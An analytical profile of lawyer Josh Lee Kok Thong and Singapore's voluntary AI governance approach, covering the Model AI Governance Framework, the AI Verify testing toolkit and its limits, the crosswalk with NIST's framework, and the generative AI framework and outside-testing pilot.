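# Josh Lee Kok Thong on Singapore's AI governance model and AI Verify

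## Josh Lee Kok Thong and Singapore's voluntary approach, 2019 to 2022

Josh Lee Kok Thong is a Singaporean lawyer who writes and speaks about how governments should oversee artificial intelligence. Since 2022 Lee has headed the Asia-Pacific office of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit organisation working on data protection and emerging technology. Much of Lee's commentary concerns Singapore, which has no general law on AI but has published voluntary guidance for companies, starting in January 2019, and later a testing toolkit called AI Verify. The European Union, by contrast, has a binding law, the AI Act, that covers AI in all sectors. This makes Singapore a useful comparison for countries unsure whether they want such a law.

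Lee now comments on Singapore's AI policy and used to help run it. After practising as an international arbitration lawyer, Lee moved to Singapore's Ministry of Law, where Lee's work included a new offence of doxxing (publishing someone's personal information to harass them). In 2019 Lee began working on AI policy as Legal Policy Manager for AI Governance. Some biographies place this job at the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, and others at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Both are right, because Singapore's data protection statute designates IMDA as the PDPC, according to a footnote in the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020).

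Sources differ on how large a part Lee played. FPF's staff profile, *Josh Lee Kok Thong*, describes Lee as managing Singapore's "overall AI governance policies". FPF's *FPF Announces new APAC Director, Hosts Panel* (2022) describes a smaller role, in which Lee spent three years at the PDPC and "helped draft" its main guidance. Lee described a still smaller role to Chua and Lin in *Conversations with Josh Lee* in 2021, while on study leave from IMDA. Lee talked of supporting the development of AI governance initiatives and mentioned drafting the second version of the guidance. The first version came out on 23 January 2019, and Lee dates the start of this work to that year, so Lee's contribution is most likely to be found in the second version. Lee also worked on IMDA's testing framework, the forerunner of AI Verify.

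That interview is the best evidence of how Lee reasoned while in government. Lee told Chua and Lin that people who worry about AI tend to picture human-looking robots that outthink them. Lee thought it more important to ask whether AI systems are fair, whether anyone can explain their decisions, and how to keep a person in control of a task without losing the gains from automation. Lee had four tests for policy in general: what a measure does for Singapore and Singaporeans, what the public thinks of it, what other countries' experience teaches, and whether the benefits outweigh the costs and risks. These tests don't inherently favour voluntary guidance and would equally support a statute that met them. As an official on leave, Lee was unlikely to criticise the policy in public.

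FPF has its own ties to the regulator. According to FPF's *The Asia-Pacific Team*, the PDPC hosted the first event of FPF's Asia-Pacific office in 2021. In July 2022, FPF held a panel during the PDPC's data protection week, with the newly appointed Lee as a speaker. In July 2025, Lee moderated a joint IMDA and FPF workshop on IMDA's guidance for companies using generative AI, according to the programme (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). In July 2026, FPF ran several events at a festival hosted by the PDPC and IMDA. *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026* (Koek and Curatella, 2026) describes these events and still gives Lee's title as managing director.

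FPF promises "strict neutrality" and denies that it lobbies or represents its members' interests, though a council of member companies advises its Asia-Pacific office. The law firm Rajah & Tann also supports the office, and Lee advises the firm's regional network, according to TechLaw.Fest's *Mr Josh Lee Kok Thong*. Lee also teaches AI law, policy and ethics as an adjunct at Singapore Management University and co-founded LawTech.Asia, an online publication on law and technology. These ties are a reason to give Lee's praise of Singapore's approach less weight than Lee's criticisms of it, though they don't prove bias.

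### The Model Framework

Lee helped draft guidance called the Model AI Governance Framework (Model Framework). Singapore's communications minister launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) described it as a "living document" that would change as companies used it. The PDPC published the second edition a year later, in January 2020.

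FPF explained the Model Framework in a 2023 blog post, *AI Verify*, which is mostly about the toolkit. The post names no author. FPF's website lists it under Lee's name, but the same list includes a guest article that Lee only co-edited, Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The post is therefore best read as FPF's account, published while Lee led its Asia-Pacific office, rather than as Lee's own words.

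FPF describes the Model Framework as guidance for private companies that deploy AI at scale. It says that public agencies follow separate internal guidelines and that the development of AI falls outside the framework's scope. The PDPC's text is addressed to companies that deploy AI, and it excludes those that only update off-the-shelf software that now includes some. But the PDPC also recognises that some companies build their own models, and one section gives advice on developing and selecting them. That includes plenty of guidance on training that would be relevant to, for example, a bank training its own credit-scoring model.

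The first principle is that companies using AI to make decisions should make sure the process is explainable, transparent and fair. The second is that AI should be human-centric, meaning that people's well-being and safety are the primary considerations when a company designs, develops or uses it. The PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible and asks companies to get as close as they can. It took existing ethical principles and tried to turn them into practical steps for companies.

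Those things fall into four areas. The first, internal governance, covers who in the company answers for an AI system and how problems reach management. Mastercard, one of the PDPC's examples, scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council of senior staff, while the low-risk ones go ahead without review. The second area is the level of human involvement in decisions. The third, operations management, involves knowing where data came from, keeping training data separate from testing data, reducing bias, and regularly reviewing and retuning the model. The fourth is communication with the people affected, which includes telling them that the company uses AI, explaining what a decision may mean for them, and giving them a way to ask for a review.

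In a June 2019 consultation response, LawTech.Asia argued that the Model Framework "could go further" in elaborating its guidelines and should state its aims more specifically. The publication's team signed the response collectively, so it may not reflect Lee's own view. The PDPC made the second edition more concrete by adding company examples to each section and advice on choosing which measures to prioritise, although in the foreword the minister credits the improvements to companies that had adopted AI and to international expert groups.

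### Deciding how much a human should be involved

The most distinctive tool in the Model Framework is a matrix for deciding how closely a person should supervise an AI system. The PDPC distinguishes three levels. With a human *in* the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. With a human *over* the loop, the AI runs on its own, but a person monitors it and can take control. With a human *out of* the loop, the AI decides and nobody can override it. A company chooses a level by assessing how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

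A hypothetical streaming service recommends films, and one in three of its suggestions is bad. Harm is probable but minor, since a bad suggestion means a dull evening, so the service can leave humans out of the loop. The PDPC reaches the same conclusion for an online shop that recommends food. Severity is low because the shopper decides whether to buy, so the probability of harm hardly matters.

A triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency might send only one patient in a thousand to the wrong end of the queue. Harm is far less likely than with the films, but that one patient may be having a heart attack. The PDPC considers probability and severity separately. If the hospital multiplied them instead, a low enough error rate could justify having no human involved. In a footnote, the PDPC adds other factors, such as whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether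 it is feasible for a person to take part. The harm in triage is physical and may be irreversible, and a nurse is already there. That points to a human in the loop, with the tool suggesting a ranking and the nurse assigning it.

The matrix gives a company an orderly way to discuss human oversight, but the company still has to decide how much to use. A hospital with too few nurses, for example, might prefer to have one nurse watch the queue and step in when something looks wrong, which is a human-over-the-loop approach. The PDPC does not prescribe a level of oversight for harm that is severe but unlikely, and it leaves each company to define harm and estimate its severity and probability. For safety-critical systems, however, it advises that a person should be able to take control, or that the system should be able to shut down safely where human control is impossible.

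Computer Weekly reported that DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix when it deployed an AI model against money laundering and chose a human over the loop. The DBS case comes from the Compendium of Use Cases, a collection of company examples that the PDPC published alongside the second edition. The other companion document was the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, which the PDPC and IMDA developed with the World Economic Forum. The guide takes a company through questions about its reasons for deploying AI and then through each of the four areas, according to its contents in the PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*.

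The compendium is good evidence that a willing company can apply the guidance, but it offers little evidence that the guidance reduces harm, because it doesn't compare companies that followed the guidance with companies that did not. The guide has a similar weakness because companies use it to assess themselves. Even algorithm audits, which examine how a model actually operates, were to happen only when a regulator asked for one as part of a forensic investigation.

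### Why Singapore chose a light touch

*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) calls this arrangement "quasi-regulation", a term from the legal scholar Jerrold Soh and co-authors. The government tries to influence what businesses do without making formal rules. FPF gives two reasons why Singapore chose this approach.

The first is economic. Singapore's national AI strategy aims to make the country a global hub for developing and deploying AI, and the government sees the technology as a way to grow the economy and improve people's lives. Heavy-handed rules might stifle innovation and drive investment elsewhere. This is plausible, but FPF offers no evidence of how much investment a binding rule would have driven away. The argument also applies more to clumsy regulation than to regulation in general. A narrow law on medical AI, for example, might reassure hospitals enough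 to increase adoption.

The other reason is Singapore's size. FPF calls the country a "price-taker", an economics term for a seller that has to accept the market price because it is too small to affect it. A country of Singapore's size will likewise have to accept the AI rules that larger powers settle on, so it tries to "take the world where it is" rather than draw up new principles.

That explains why the PDPC reused existing principles, but it explains less well why the guidance is voluntary, since a small state can copy a binding law as easily as a voluntary code. The argument is stronger when it is about timing. Lee recalled in the interview with Chua and Lin that in 2019 the world was still working out which ethical principles should apply to AI. The European Union did not produce a draft AI Act until April 2021. A country that expects to live with other people's rules has good reason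 not to pass a statute it may soon have to rewrite. But this argument weakens as the larger powers settle on their rules, and it never described all of Singapore's ambition. Allen and colleagues read the Davos launch as a bid to be an early mover that was also open for business, which is not how a pure price-taker behaves.

They also give a reason that FPF's account omits, and it may explain more than the other two. Singapore's government can legislate quickly when it wants to, and it has acted decisively in other fields, such as crypto assets, so it risks little by waiting. Voluntary guidance is riskier where a legislature needs years to respond after something goes wrong.

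The government's position has changed little since. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation* (Harjani, 2025) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong spoke at Davos in 2025 of a "very light touch in terms of regulation".

### The law that already applies

At a webinar in August 2024, Lee argued that Singapore's lack of a general AI law does not leave AI in a "legal vacuum", because the Personal Data Protection Act and other existing laws still apply. The wording comes from the organiser's summary, the National Youth Council's *Harnessing the Potential of GenAI in Singapore and ASEAN* (2024), and may not be Lee's exact words.

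This is correct in substance, and the PDPC made the same point early on in the Model Framework. The 2020 edition warns companies that adopting it does not excuse them from complying with current law, including rules for sectors such as finance and healthcare. Allen and colleagues add that people who are injured or lose money because of an AI system can sue in tort or contract or rely on the Sale of Goods Act, and that the Road Traffic Act and the Health Products Act cover particular uses of AI. Singapore still had no general AI law in 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), but parliament had kept adding narrower ones. The Legal 500 lists two from 2025. One makes it easier to prosecute people who use generative AI to produce child abuse material or wholly synthetic images of a person, and the other lets victims of "inauthentic material abuse" sue.

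Existing law can apply without being adequate. Most of these remedies come after the harm, and the injured person has to bring the claim. Singapore has no product liability statute to make that easier. The data protection act covers personal data, which leaves out much of what the Model Framework asks for. For example, a company can handle an applicant's data lawfully and still reject the applicant through a process nobody can explain. Lee does not seem to think law is enough either. "The law sets the outer boundaries," Lee told The Peak in *Singapore's effortless digital habits obscure a real issue*, and argued that awareness and the right mindset have to grow inside organisations.

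At the 2024 webinar, Lee also conceded that putting data protection law into practice was a significant challenge because AI systems can access so much data, and thought more guidance from the regulators would be worthwhile. The PDPC finalised guidelines on personal data in generative AI in July 2026. Koek and Curatella report that a company seeking consent to train AI models on people's data must now state that purpose explicitly, and that a vague reference to developing new products is not enough.

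## How AI Verify works and what it can show, 2022 to 2023

The Model Framework gave companies advice on using AI responsibly but no standard way to show outsiders they had followed it. To fill this gap, Singapore developed AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with accompanying software. The communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced it at Davos in May 2022.

### Why Singapore built a testing tool

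In its 2023 post on the toolkit, FPF traces the project to a European Commission white paper on AI that leaked in January 2020. The Commission published the official version in February, setting out plans for binding rules. Those rules were likely to apply to companies outside Europe, so a Singaporean developer could have to comply whatever its own government decided. FPF adds that consumers increasingly wanted evidence that AI was trustworthy, and that companies lacked common international standards to test against.

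FPF says only that the PDPC "seemed" to have these things in mind. The dates fit, since the PDPC issued its first outline, *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), three months after the Commission's draft AI Act. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is an early release with just enough features to get feedback.) But the PDPC gave a simpler reason in that outline. It wanted to turn ethical principles into something a company could test, and it mentioned the European Union only as one source of those principles. Lee's earlier work on the framework may have given FPF some insight into the PDPC's motives, but it also makes FPF's account less independent.

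FPF lists four aims for AI Verify. Companies would set performance benchmarks for their AI systems and show customers and employees that they met them. Selling in several countries would be easier because IMDA would map AI Verify onto other frameworks. IMDA would also collect the benchmarks and practices companies used and feed them into international standards. Finally, Singapore would gain a local community of developers, testing firms, advisers and researchers. The plan to influence international standards is in some tension with FPF's description of Singapore as a price-taker.

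### Eleven principles and three technical tests

AI Verify consists of a testing framework, which sets out what to check, and a toolkit, which is the software for running the tests and recording the answers. The PDPC's 2021 outline had twelve principles in four groups. By the launch, the designers had merged repeatability with reproducibility and given transparency its own group, which left eleven principles in five "pillars".

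A company assesses itself against these principles through technical tests, which measure the AI model by running software on it, and process checks, which establish whether the company has documents showing that it followed a stated practice. The first version covered eight of the eleven principles. All eight had process checks, but only explainability, robustness and fairness also had technical tests.

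The table compares that version with a sample report from a year later, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023). The foundation, a non-profit, now oversees the software. Its sample report covers a mock credit-risk model at an invented company.

| Pillar | Principle | First version, 2022 | Process checks, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about the use of AI | Transparency | Process checks only | 8 |
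| Understanding decisions | Explainability | Technical test and process checks | 1 |
| Understanding decisions | Repeatability and reproducibility | Process checks only | 15 |
| Safety and resilience | Safety | Process checks only | 9 |
| Safety and resilience | Security | Neither | 14 |
| Safety and resilience | Robustness | Technical test and process checks | 7 |
| Fairness | Fairness | Technical test and process checks | 10 |
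| Fairness | Data governance | Neither | 4 |
| Management and oversight | Accountability | Process checks only | 8 |
| Management and oversight | Human agency and oversight | Process checks only | 8 |
| Management and oversight | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Neither | 1 |

Three of the officials responsible, Yeong, Lee and Tan (2023), wrote in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* that AI Verify left out security and data governance because both already had well-developed testing regimes internationally. (This Lee is Lee Wan Sie, an IMDA director.) That is a fair reason not to duplicate the work, but the omission meant that readers of an early AI Verify report would learn little about how the company had looked after its training data. The officials gave no reason for leaving out inclusive growth, which seems hard to measure with software.

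By June 2023 AI Verify had 85 process checks, with at least one for every principle. Technical tests still covered only three principles. Safety was not one of them, so a company could complete the safety section without running any technical tests on its model.

### Explainability from definition to threshold

FPF uses explainability to show how the framework turns a principle into a test. The framework first defines explainability as the "ability to assess the factors that led to" a system's decision and its overall behaviour, outcomes and implications.

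The testable criteria come below the definition and describe what a company can do to follow the principle. Explainability has two criteria. A developer can run methods that reveal what drives the model's output, and can show a preference for models that produce explanations of their decisions or are easy to interpret.

Each criterion has a testing process. For the first, the company measures how much each input, such as income, contributes to the output. For the second, it writes down why it chose this model, what risks it saw and what trade-offs it made.

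The metric is the evidence the process produces. Technical evidence is a list of contributing inputs from a tool such as SHAP or LIME, and documentary evidence is a record that the company weighed the risks and trade-offs before choosing.

The threshold comes last and is the value that separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one. The first version had no thresholds for explainability or anything else.

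SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. It estimates how much the prediction changes when one input is added to different combinations of the others, then averages those changes. The AI Verify Foundation's sample report includes a chart that ranks the inputs by the average size of their effect across all applicants, ignoring whether the effect was positive or negative. A lender can see from the chart that income matters a great deal, but not whether a higher income helps. The chart also doesn't show what counted against a particular rejected applicant.

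In the sample, the loan amount matters most, followed by income and age. Gender and race come fourth and fifth out of eight. The data are made up, but a real credit model that relied on race would alarm most people. The foundation doesn't mention race in its commentary on the chart. It suggests that the company consider sharing the factors with stakeholders, or group them into broader categories if sharing would compromise confidential information. So the test can show the lender's staff that a model uses race, but the lender decides whether to tell anyone else.

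### What the toolkit does

The toolkit mostly packages open-source libraries that data scientists already used. FPF names SHAP for explainability, the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit for robustness, and AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness. AI Verify adds a single interface that guides the user through the tests, and a report that both managers and engineers can read. A company installs the software on its own premises, so it doesn't have to send its model or its customers' data elsewhere.

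The user supplies the model and test data, runs the technical tests and answers each process check with "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable". In the foundation's sample, the fictional company answers "Yes" 32 times, "No" 29 times and "Not Applicable" 24 times. Each "No" counts as a possible risk for the company to assess, so the report can at least record unfavourable answers.

The tests work only on supervised-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, such as past loans marked as repaid or not. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* limits them to models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, using most tabular and image data. This covers plenty of business software but not chatbots, for which separate tests came later.

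Even within those limits, some of the tests were rough. The robustness test alters the inputs in ways designed to make the model change its answer, then compares its accuracy before and after. In the AI Verify Foundation's sample, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. But the test changed one applicant's age from 86 to 0 and gender code from 1 to more than 233,600. No real applicant would have these values, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a typing error or an unusual applicant. The foundation warns that the method comes from image testing and that its results need caution when the data are in tables, as loan applications usually are.

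### A loan model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another

If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B, statisticians call the gap of 15 percentage points the statistical parity difference. FPF's later post, *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, lists this as one of the measures AI Verify can help a company test.

AI Verify's reports can present the same gap in other ways. In its guide for users, the AI Verify Foundation defines "disparate impact" as the ratio between the groups' positive predictions, which here is 450 divided by 600, or 0.75. "Equal selection parity" is the difference in their number, which is 150. (A difference in numbers only makes sense for groups of similar size. If group B had 2,000 applicants, it would get 900 approvals and appear to be the favoured group.)

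The AI Verify Foundation's sample report says that a ratio closer to 1 or a smaller difference is better, but it sets no threshold at which the sample company, a lender, would fail. For the error rates the company chose to measure, the foundation recommends no further action if the company considers the gap "negligible and acceptable". Otherwise, it recommends that the company look for bias in its data, review its model or adjust the results afterwards.

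A different metric can make the gap disappear. Imagine that 600 people in group A and 450 in group B would repay a loan, and that the model approves exactly those people. It has then approved every creditworthy applicant in both groups. On "true positive rate parity", which compares how often the model correctly approves people who would repay, the gap is zero. To equalise approvals, the lender would have to lend to 150 people in group B who will default, or turn away 150 in group A who would have repaid, or do some of both. (In practice, the lender doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can only estimate these error rates.)

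Which number matters depends on what the lender owes group B, particularly if past discrimination is why fewer of its members can repay. The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that there are more than 20 fairness metrics and that no system can satisfy them all at once. Its toolkit helps users choose with three questions: what they consider fair, whose treatment worries them most, and how heavily the final decision depends on the model. In the foundation's example, an employer cares most about offering jobs to qualified candidates and has a person involved in the decision, so the relevant metric is true positive rate parity. An employer who cared about equal representation instead would need a different metric.

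The example supports FPF's central claim that AI Verify provides "verifiability" without defining ethical standards. The test would refute a claim by the lender that it approves both groups at the same rate, but support a claim that it is equally good at identifying creditworthy people in both. If the lender claimed only to be fair, the software couldn't verify that until someone chose a metric and decided how large a gap is tolerable, so AI Verify offers less than the word "verifiability" suggests.

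The other half of the claim needs a small qualification. AI Verify has no pass mark, but its designers still took a view on how companies ought to behave when choosing which principles to include and which practices to check. For example, one check is whether a company has evidence that the people reviewing a model did not build it.

### How much a company's own tests can prove

In AI Verify's launch announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), the Ministry of Communications and Information and its partner agencies warned that testing doesn't guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. FPF repeats the warning and adds that companies run the tests themselves. Self-testing protects their code and data, as FPF says, but it is also the main reason to doubt the results.

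The lender in the example chooses the test data, the metric and the size of gap it will accept. It also tells the software which characteristics to compare, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* explains. If the lender enters gender but leaves out race, the fairness result won't cover race. The full sample report prints every fairness metric in an annex, which makes it harder for a company to rely on one favourable metric. But the foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) also advertises reports customised to a company's needs, and outsiders can't rerun the test without the model and data.

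The process checks are weaker evidence. One of the checks on human oversight is for a document that defines whether a person is in, over or out of the loop. The lender can produce that document and truthfully answer "Yes" even if its staff approve every recommendation within seconds. A customer who sees many pages of completed checks could easily be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

The PDPC explained the missing thresholds in 2021, writing that AI was developing quickly and that accepted thresholds "often do not exist". It planned to develop them for particular contexts in later versions. That plan is reasonable, because a gap that is harmless in film recommendations may be unacceptable in lending, and only ten companies had tried the product or commented on it before the launch. A threshold chosen that early could have become a target that companies met without thinking further.

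Some thresholds did already exist, however. In 1978, US regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a selection ratio below four-fifths in hiring was generally evidence of adverse impact. The lender's 0.75 would fall below that. AI Verify could have printed such figures as reference points without adopting them as pass marks. The argument that thresholds were premature also gets weaker with time. The AI Verify Foundation now lists four key elements in its description of the *AI Verify Testing Framework* (principles, outcomes, processes and evidence), and thresholds are no longer among them.

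Companies can respond to the complaint about self-testing by hiring outside testers, but AI Verify does not require them to, and a lender with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's website, anticipated independent testers and certification bodies that would approve their reports, and FPF's later post confirms that AI Verify allows third-party testing. The value of that testing also depends on the quality of the testers. The AI Verify Foundation now offers outside testing firms accreditation valid for 12 months, which helps with quality but does not address companies that never hire an outside tester.

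Other jurisdictions, like Singapore, often rely on companies to check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions on evaluating AI and finds that 90 provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. These provisions concern general-purpose AI rather than credit models, but they suggest that the objection applies well beyond AI Verify.

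On balance, the objection is right about what AI Verify can prove to outsiders. The toolkit is more useful to a lender that wants to find problems in its own model than to an applicant deciding whether to trust the lender, though even that lender has to define for itself what counts as a problem.

### FPF's conditions for success

FPF concluded in 2023 that AI Verify would probably need wider recognition and adoption to succeed, and it set three conditions, including access at little or no cost. At the time, only organisations that had registered for the pilot could use the toolkit.

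Another was that IMDA convince companies of the tool's value. FPF thought IMDA would have to show that AI Verify was technically and procedurally sound, that it could handle more and newer kinds of models and data, and that it didn't endanger commercial secrets. Companies could install the tool on their own premises, which did much to protect their secrets. The robustness test and the lack of support for generative AI show that much remained to be done on the other two points.

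Finally, and "perhaps most importantly", FPF set the condition that AI Verify stay relevant to other frameworks. It named the European Union's AI Act, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and Singapore's own Model Framework. A company selling in Europe would have little reason to run Singapore's voluntary tests if the results did not help it comply with European law.

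## Open-source release, the US crosswalk and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Singapore addressed access first. In June 2023, Josephine Teo announced that AI Verify would become open-source software, which anyone can download and modify without joining a pilot. The AI Verify Foundation, a new subsidiary of IMDA, would oversee it. The open-source release met FPF's condition of access at little or no cost, at least for the software itself. Answering the 85 process checks still takes staff time, which is a greater burden for a small company than for a bank.

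### Who runs AI Verify and who uses it

According to Microsoft's launch announcement, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, seven "premier members" set the foundation's strategy and decide what it develops next. They are IMDA, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, IBM, Red Hat, which IBM owns, and Aicadium, an AI company set up by Singapore's state investor, Temasek.

The companies that steer AI Verify know a lot about building and testing AI, and outsiders can inspect the open-source code for signs of favouritism. But the companies also sell AI products, so they have little commercial reason to push for pass marks, which AI Verify lacks. There is no sign that they have weakened a test, though a customer reading an AI Verify report should know about their role.

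It is harder to tell how many companies use the toolkit. More than 50 expressed interest in the pilot, and the AI Verify Foundation started with more than 50 general members, including Meta, DBS and Singapore Airlines. By mid-2025 it had 200 members, according to *What's next?*, a page on its plans. Access has clearly improved, but these figures don't show whether more companies now test their AI, because a company can join without testing anything or download the software without joining.

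### The crosswalk with the United States

FPF had thought the condition about other countries' frameworks might matter most. In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk, a document that maps the parts of AI Verify to those of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary and came out in January 2023. FPF's website lists a post explaining the crosswalk under Lee's name, but the same caution about authorship applies as for the earlier post on AI Verify.

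NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A lender that uses a model to approve loans would *govern* by deciding who is responsible for the model and which policies apply to it. It would *map* by working out who will use the model, whom a wrong decision could hurt, and whether to build the model. It would *measure* by testing for problems, such as a gap in approval rates between two groups. It would *manage* by choosing which problems to fix first, paying for the fixes and checking that they work.

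These functions contain 19 categories. The crosswalk (NIST, 2023) lists the categories in one column and the matching parts of AI Verify in the other. The matches are not one-to-one. One AI Verify process, Accountability 9.1.1, appears under both Govern 4, on a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, and Govern 5, on engaging with the people and organisations involved in AI. Measure 2, on evaluating whether systems are trustworthy, is matched to all eleven of AI Verify's principles.

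FPF attributes this to the frameworks' different purposes. NIST's is for managing risk, while AI Verify tests a particular system and the practices around it. A lender that has completed AI Verify can therefore use the crosswalk to find out which of its records relate to Govern 4, but not whether those records are enough.

In the crosswalk, the two agencies mapped only AI Verify's process checks, which are weaker evidence than its technical tests. They left out the tests because NIST's framework has no equivalent testing software. FPF points out that the tests can still be useful. One of NIST's suggested actions is to compare how a system performs for different groups, using measures such as the statistical parity difference (the gap of 15 percentage points in the earlier loan example). Another is to explain a system by showing which inputs matter most, which SHAP does.

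FPF concluded that governments can find a common language for different voluntary frameworks, and that the crosswalk offers a model for further cooperation. It also wrote that the document's practical relevance to organisations active in both countries "cannot be overstated". That claim goes too far because neither framework is law. A company that follows both avoids some duplicate work but does not meet any legal requirement by doing so.

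The European Union's AI Act, which FPF had also named in its condition, is a harder case because it is binding. NIST had already produced a crosswalk to the draft Act, so a company could in principle map AI Verify to NIST's framework and then to the Act. But each mapping is approximate, the draft was still changing, and European regulators don't have to accept results based on a crosswalk between two other governments' frameworks.

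A second crosswalk, for generative AI, followed in May 2025. NIST (2025) mapped 212 suggested actions from its generative AI guidance, most of them to one or two parts of AI Verify. That is far more precise than the 2023 version, although some of the matches look loose. Accountability 9.1.1, for example, appears beside 13 actions. The second crosswalk supports FPF's hope that the first would serve as a model, but it involves the same two countries. So far, the crosswalks have linked AI Verify to voluntary American guidance but done little to help companies comply with binding AI laws.

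### A framework for generative AI

AI Verify's tests suit only models that give one of a few possible answers, as FPF's crosswalk post noted. A loan model is one example, and the lender can often find out later whether its answer was right. A chatbot can respond to the same question in many ways, several of which may be acceptable.

IMDA's response began with a discussion paper, written with Aicadium and released alongside the foundation's launch. According to Microsoft's summary, Singapore did not then intend to pass a general AI law, because regulation works only once the tools and standards to support it are ready, and most were still being developed. This is a better argument for waiting than the fear of driving away investment, since a law requiring chatbots to be accurate would achieve little if nobody could measure their accuracy. By the same reasoning, the case for waiting gets weaker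 as testing improves, and IMDA described the work as preparation for effective regulation in the future.

The paper's ideas grew into the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (GenAI Framework). IMDA and the foundation circulated a draft in January 2024 and launched the final version on 30 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). Like the 2019 Model Framework, the new one is voluntary, but it is meant for policymakers, researchers and the public as well as companies.

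The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* has nine dimensions:

- **Accountability:** dividing responsibility among the companies behind an AI system
- **Data:** using good training data and clarifying how privacy and copyright law apply to it
- **Trusted development and deployment:** following good safety practice and publishing "food labels" that describe a model's data, test results and known risks
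- **Incident reporting:** telling the right people when something goes wrong
- **Testing and assurance:** having outsiders test AI systems
- **Security:** protecting models from new kinds of attack, such as malicious prompts
- **Content provenance:** showing people where content came from, for example with digital watermarks
- **Safety and alignment research:** finding better ways to make models do what people intend
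- **AI for public good:** widening access, improving public services and training workers

Incident reporting, security and content provenance were not among the discussion paper's six dimensions.

At the August 2024 webinar, Lee named deepfakes and disinformation as the biggest threats from generative AI, according to the National Youth Council's summary. Lee reasoned that false information damages the trust people rely on in everyday life, and that a deepfake can go viral before anyone has time to check it. Content provenance measures such as watermarks only partly address this danger. The foundation concedes that people can strip out provenance information and that, for now, only the company that added a watermark can read it. Lee advised the audience to check sensational claims against trusted news sites, which works whether or not the content has a label.

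Lee does not appear to have published a view on the GenAI Framework itself. The webinar summary describes the framework but doesn't attribute the description to Lee. The foundation thanks FPF for its feedback but doesn't say what that feedback was.

### Accountability, incident reporting and outside testing

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that uses one company's model and runs on another's servers, and the chatbot quotes a customer the wrong interest rate. The foundation recommends dividing responsibility in advance, according to how much each company controls, as cloud providers already do with their customers for security. For instance, the lender might be responsible for the documents it gives the chatbot, and the model's developer for how it trained the model.

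The foundation leaves the details to be worked out gradually and suggests that model developers take the lead, because they know their models best. This makes sense for safety, but it also lets developers propose the limits of their own liability.

The foundation also has suggestions for cases that an advance agreement doesn't cover. Developers could indemnify their customers, as some already do for copyright claims. Governments could update their laws to make it easier for people to prove that an AI product harmed them. Insurance could pay out regardless of who was at fault. Legal reform matters most for Singapore, which has no product liability statute.

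Paulger (2024) commented on this part of the draft in *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific*, an FPF study that Lee reviewed but did not write. Paulger placed Singapore among the countries that prefer voluntary guidance, developed in consultation with companies and others. Paulger found that the draft distinguished the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but less clearly than Japan's guidelines did.

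That criticism also applies to the final version, which uses "application deployers" for both the companies that build an application and those that offer it to the public. If the lender had hired a contractor to build its chatbot, the GenAI Framework would offer little guidance on dividing the blame between them.

The foundation borrows its approach to incident reporting from cybersecurity. Developers would give outside researchers a way to report flaws, then fix each flaw within a set time, typically 90 days in cybersecurity, and publish it. After an incident, a company might also have to notify the public and the government, depending on how severe it was. The foundation cites the European Union's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, but sets no deadline of its own. It also doesn't define a severe incident, so the lender could treat the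 wrong interest rate as a customer service problem even if the chatbot had misquoted thousands of people.

The section on testing and assurance responds to the objection that companies using AI Verify test themselves. The foundation wants independent testers, common methods and eventually a system of accreditation. At first, it expected outside testers to use the same methods as developers, namely benchmarks (standard sets of questions and answers) and red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). It admitted that both fall far short of a robust assessment.

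### What happened when outsiders tested real applications

The foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to try outside testing. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, they paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, or about to, with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for internal users, and twelve had a human in the loop.

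The rules avoided two weaknesses of AI Verify. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and it had to run technical tests rather than check paperwork. The testers also examined the whole application instead of only the underlying model. For the lender, this means testing whether the chatbot finds the right document and quotes the right rate, which a general test of the model wouldn't reveal.

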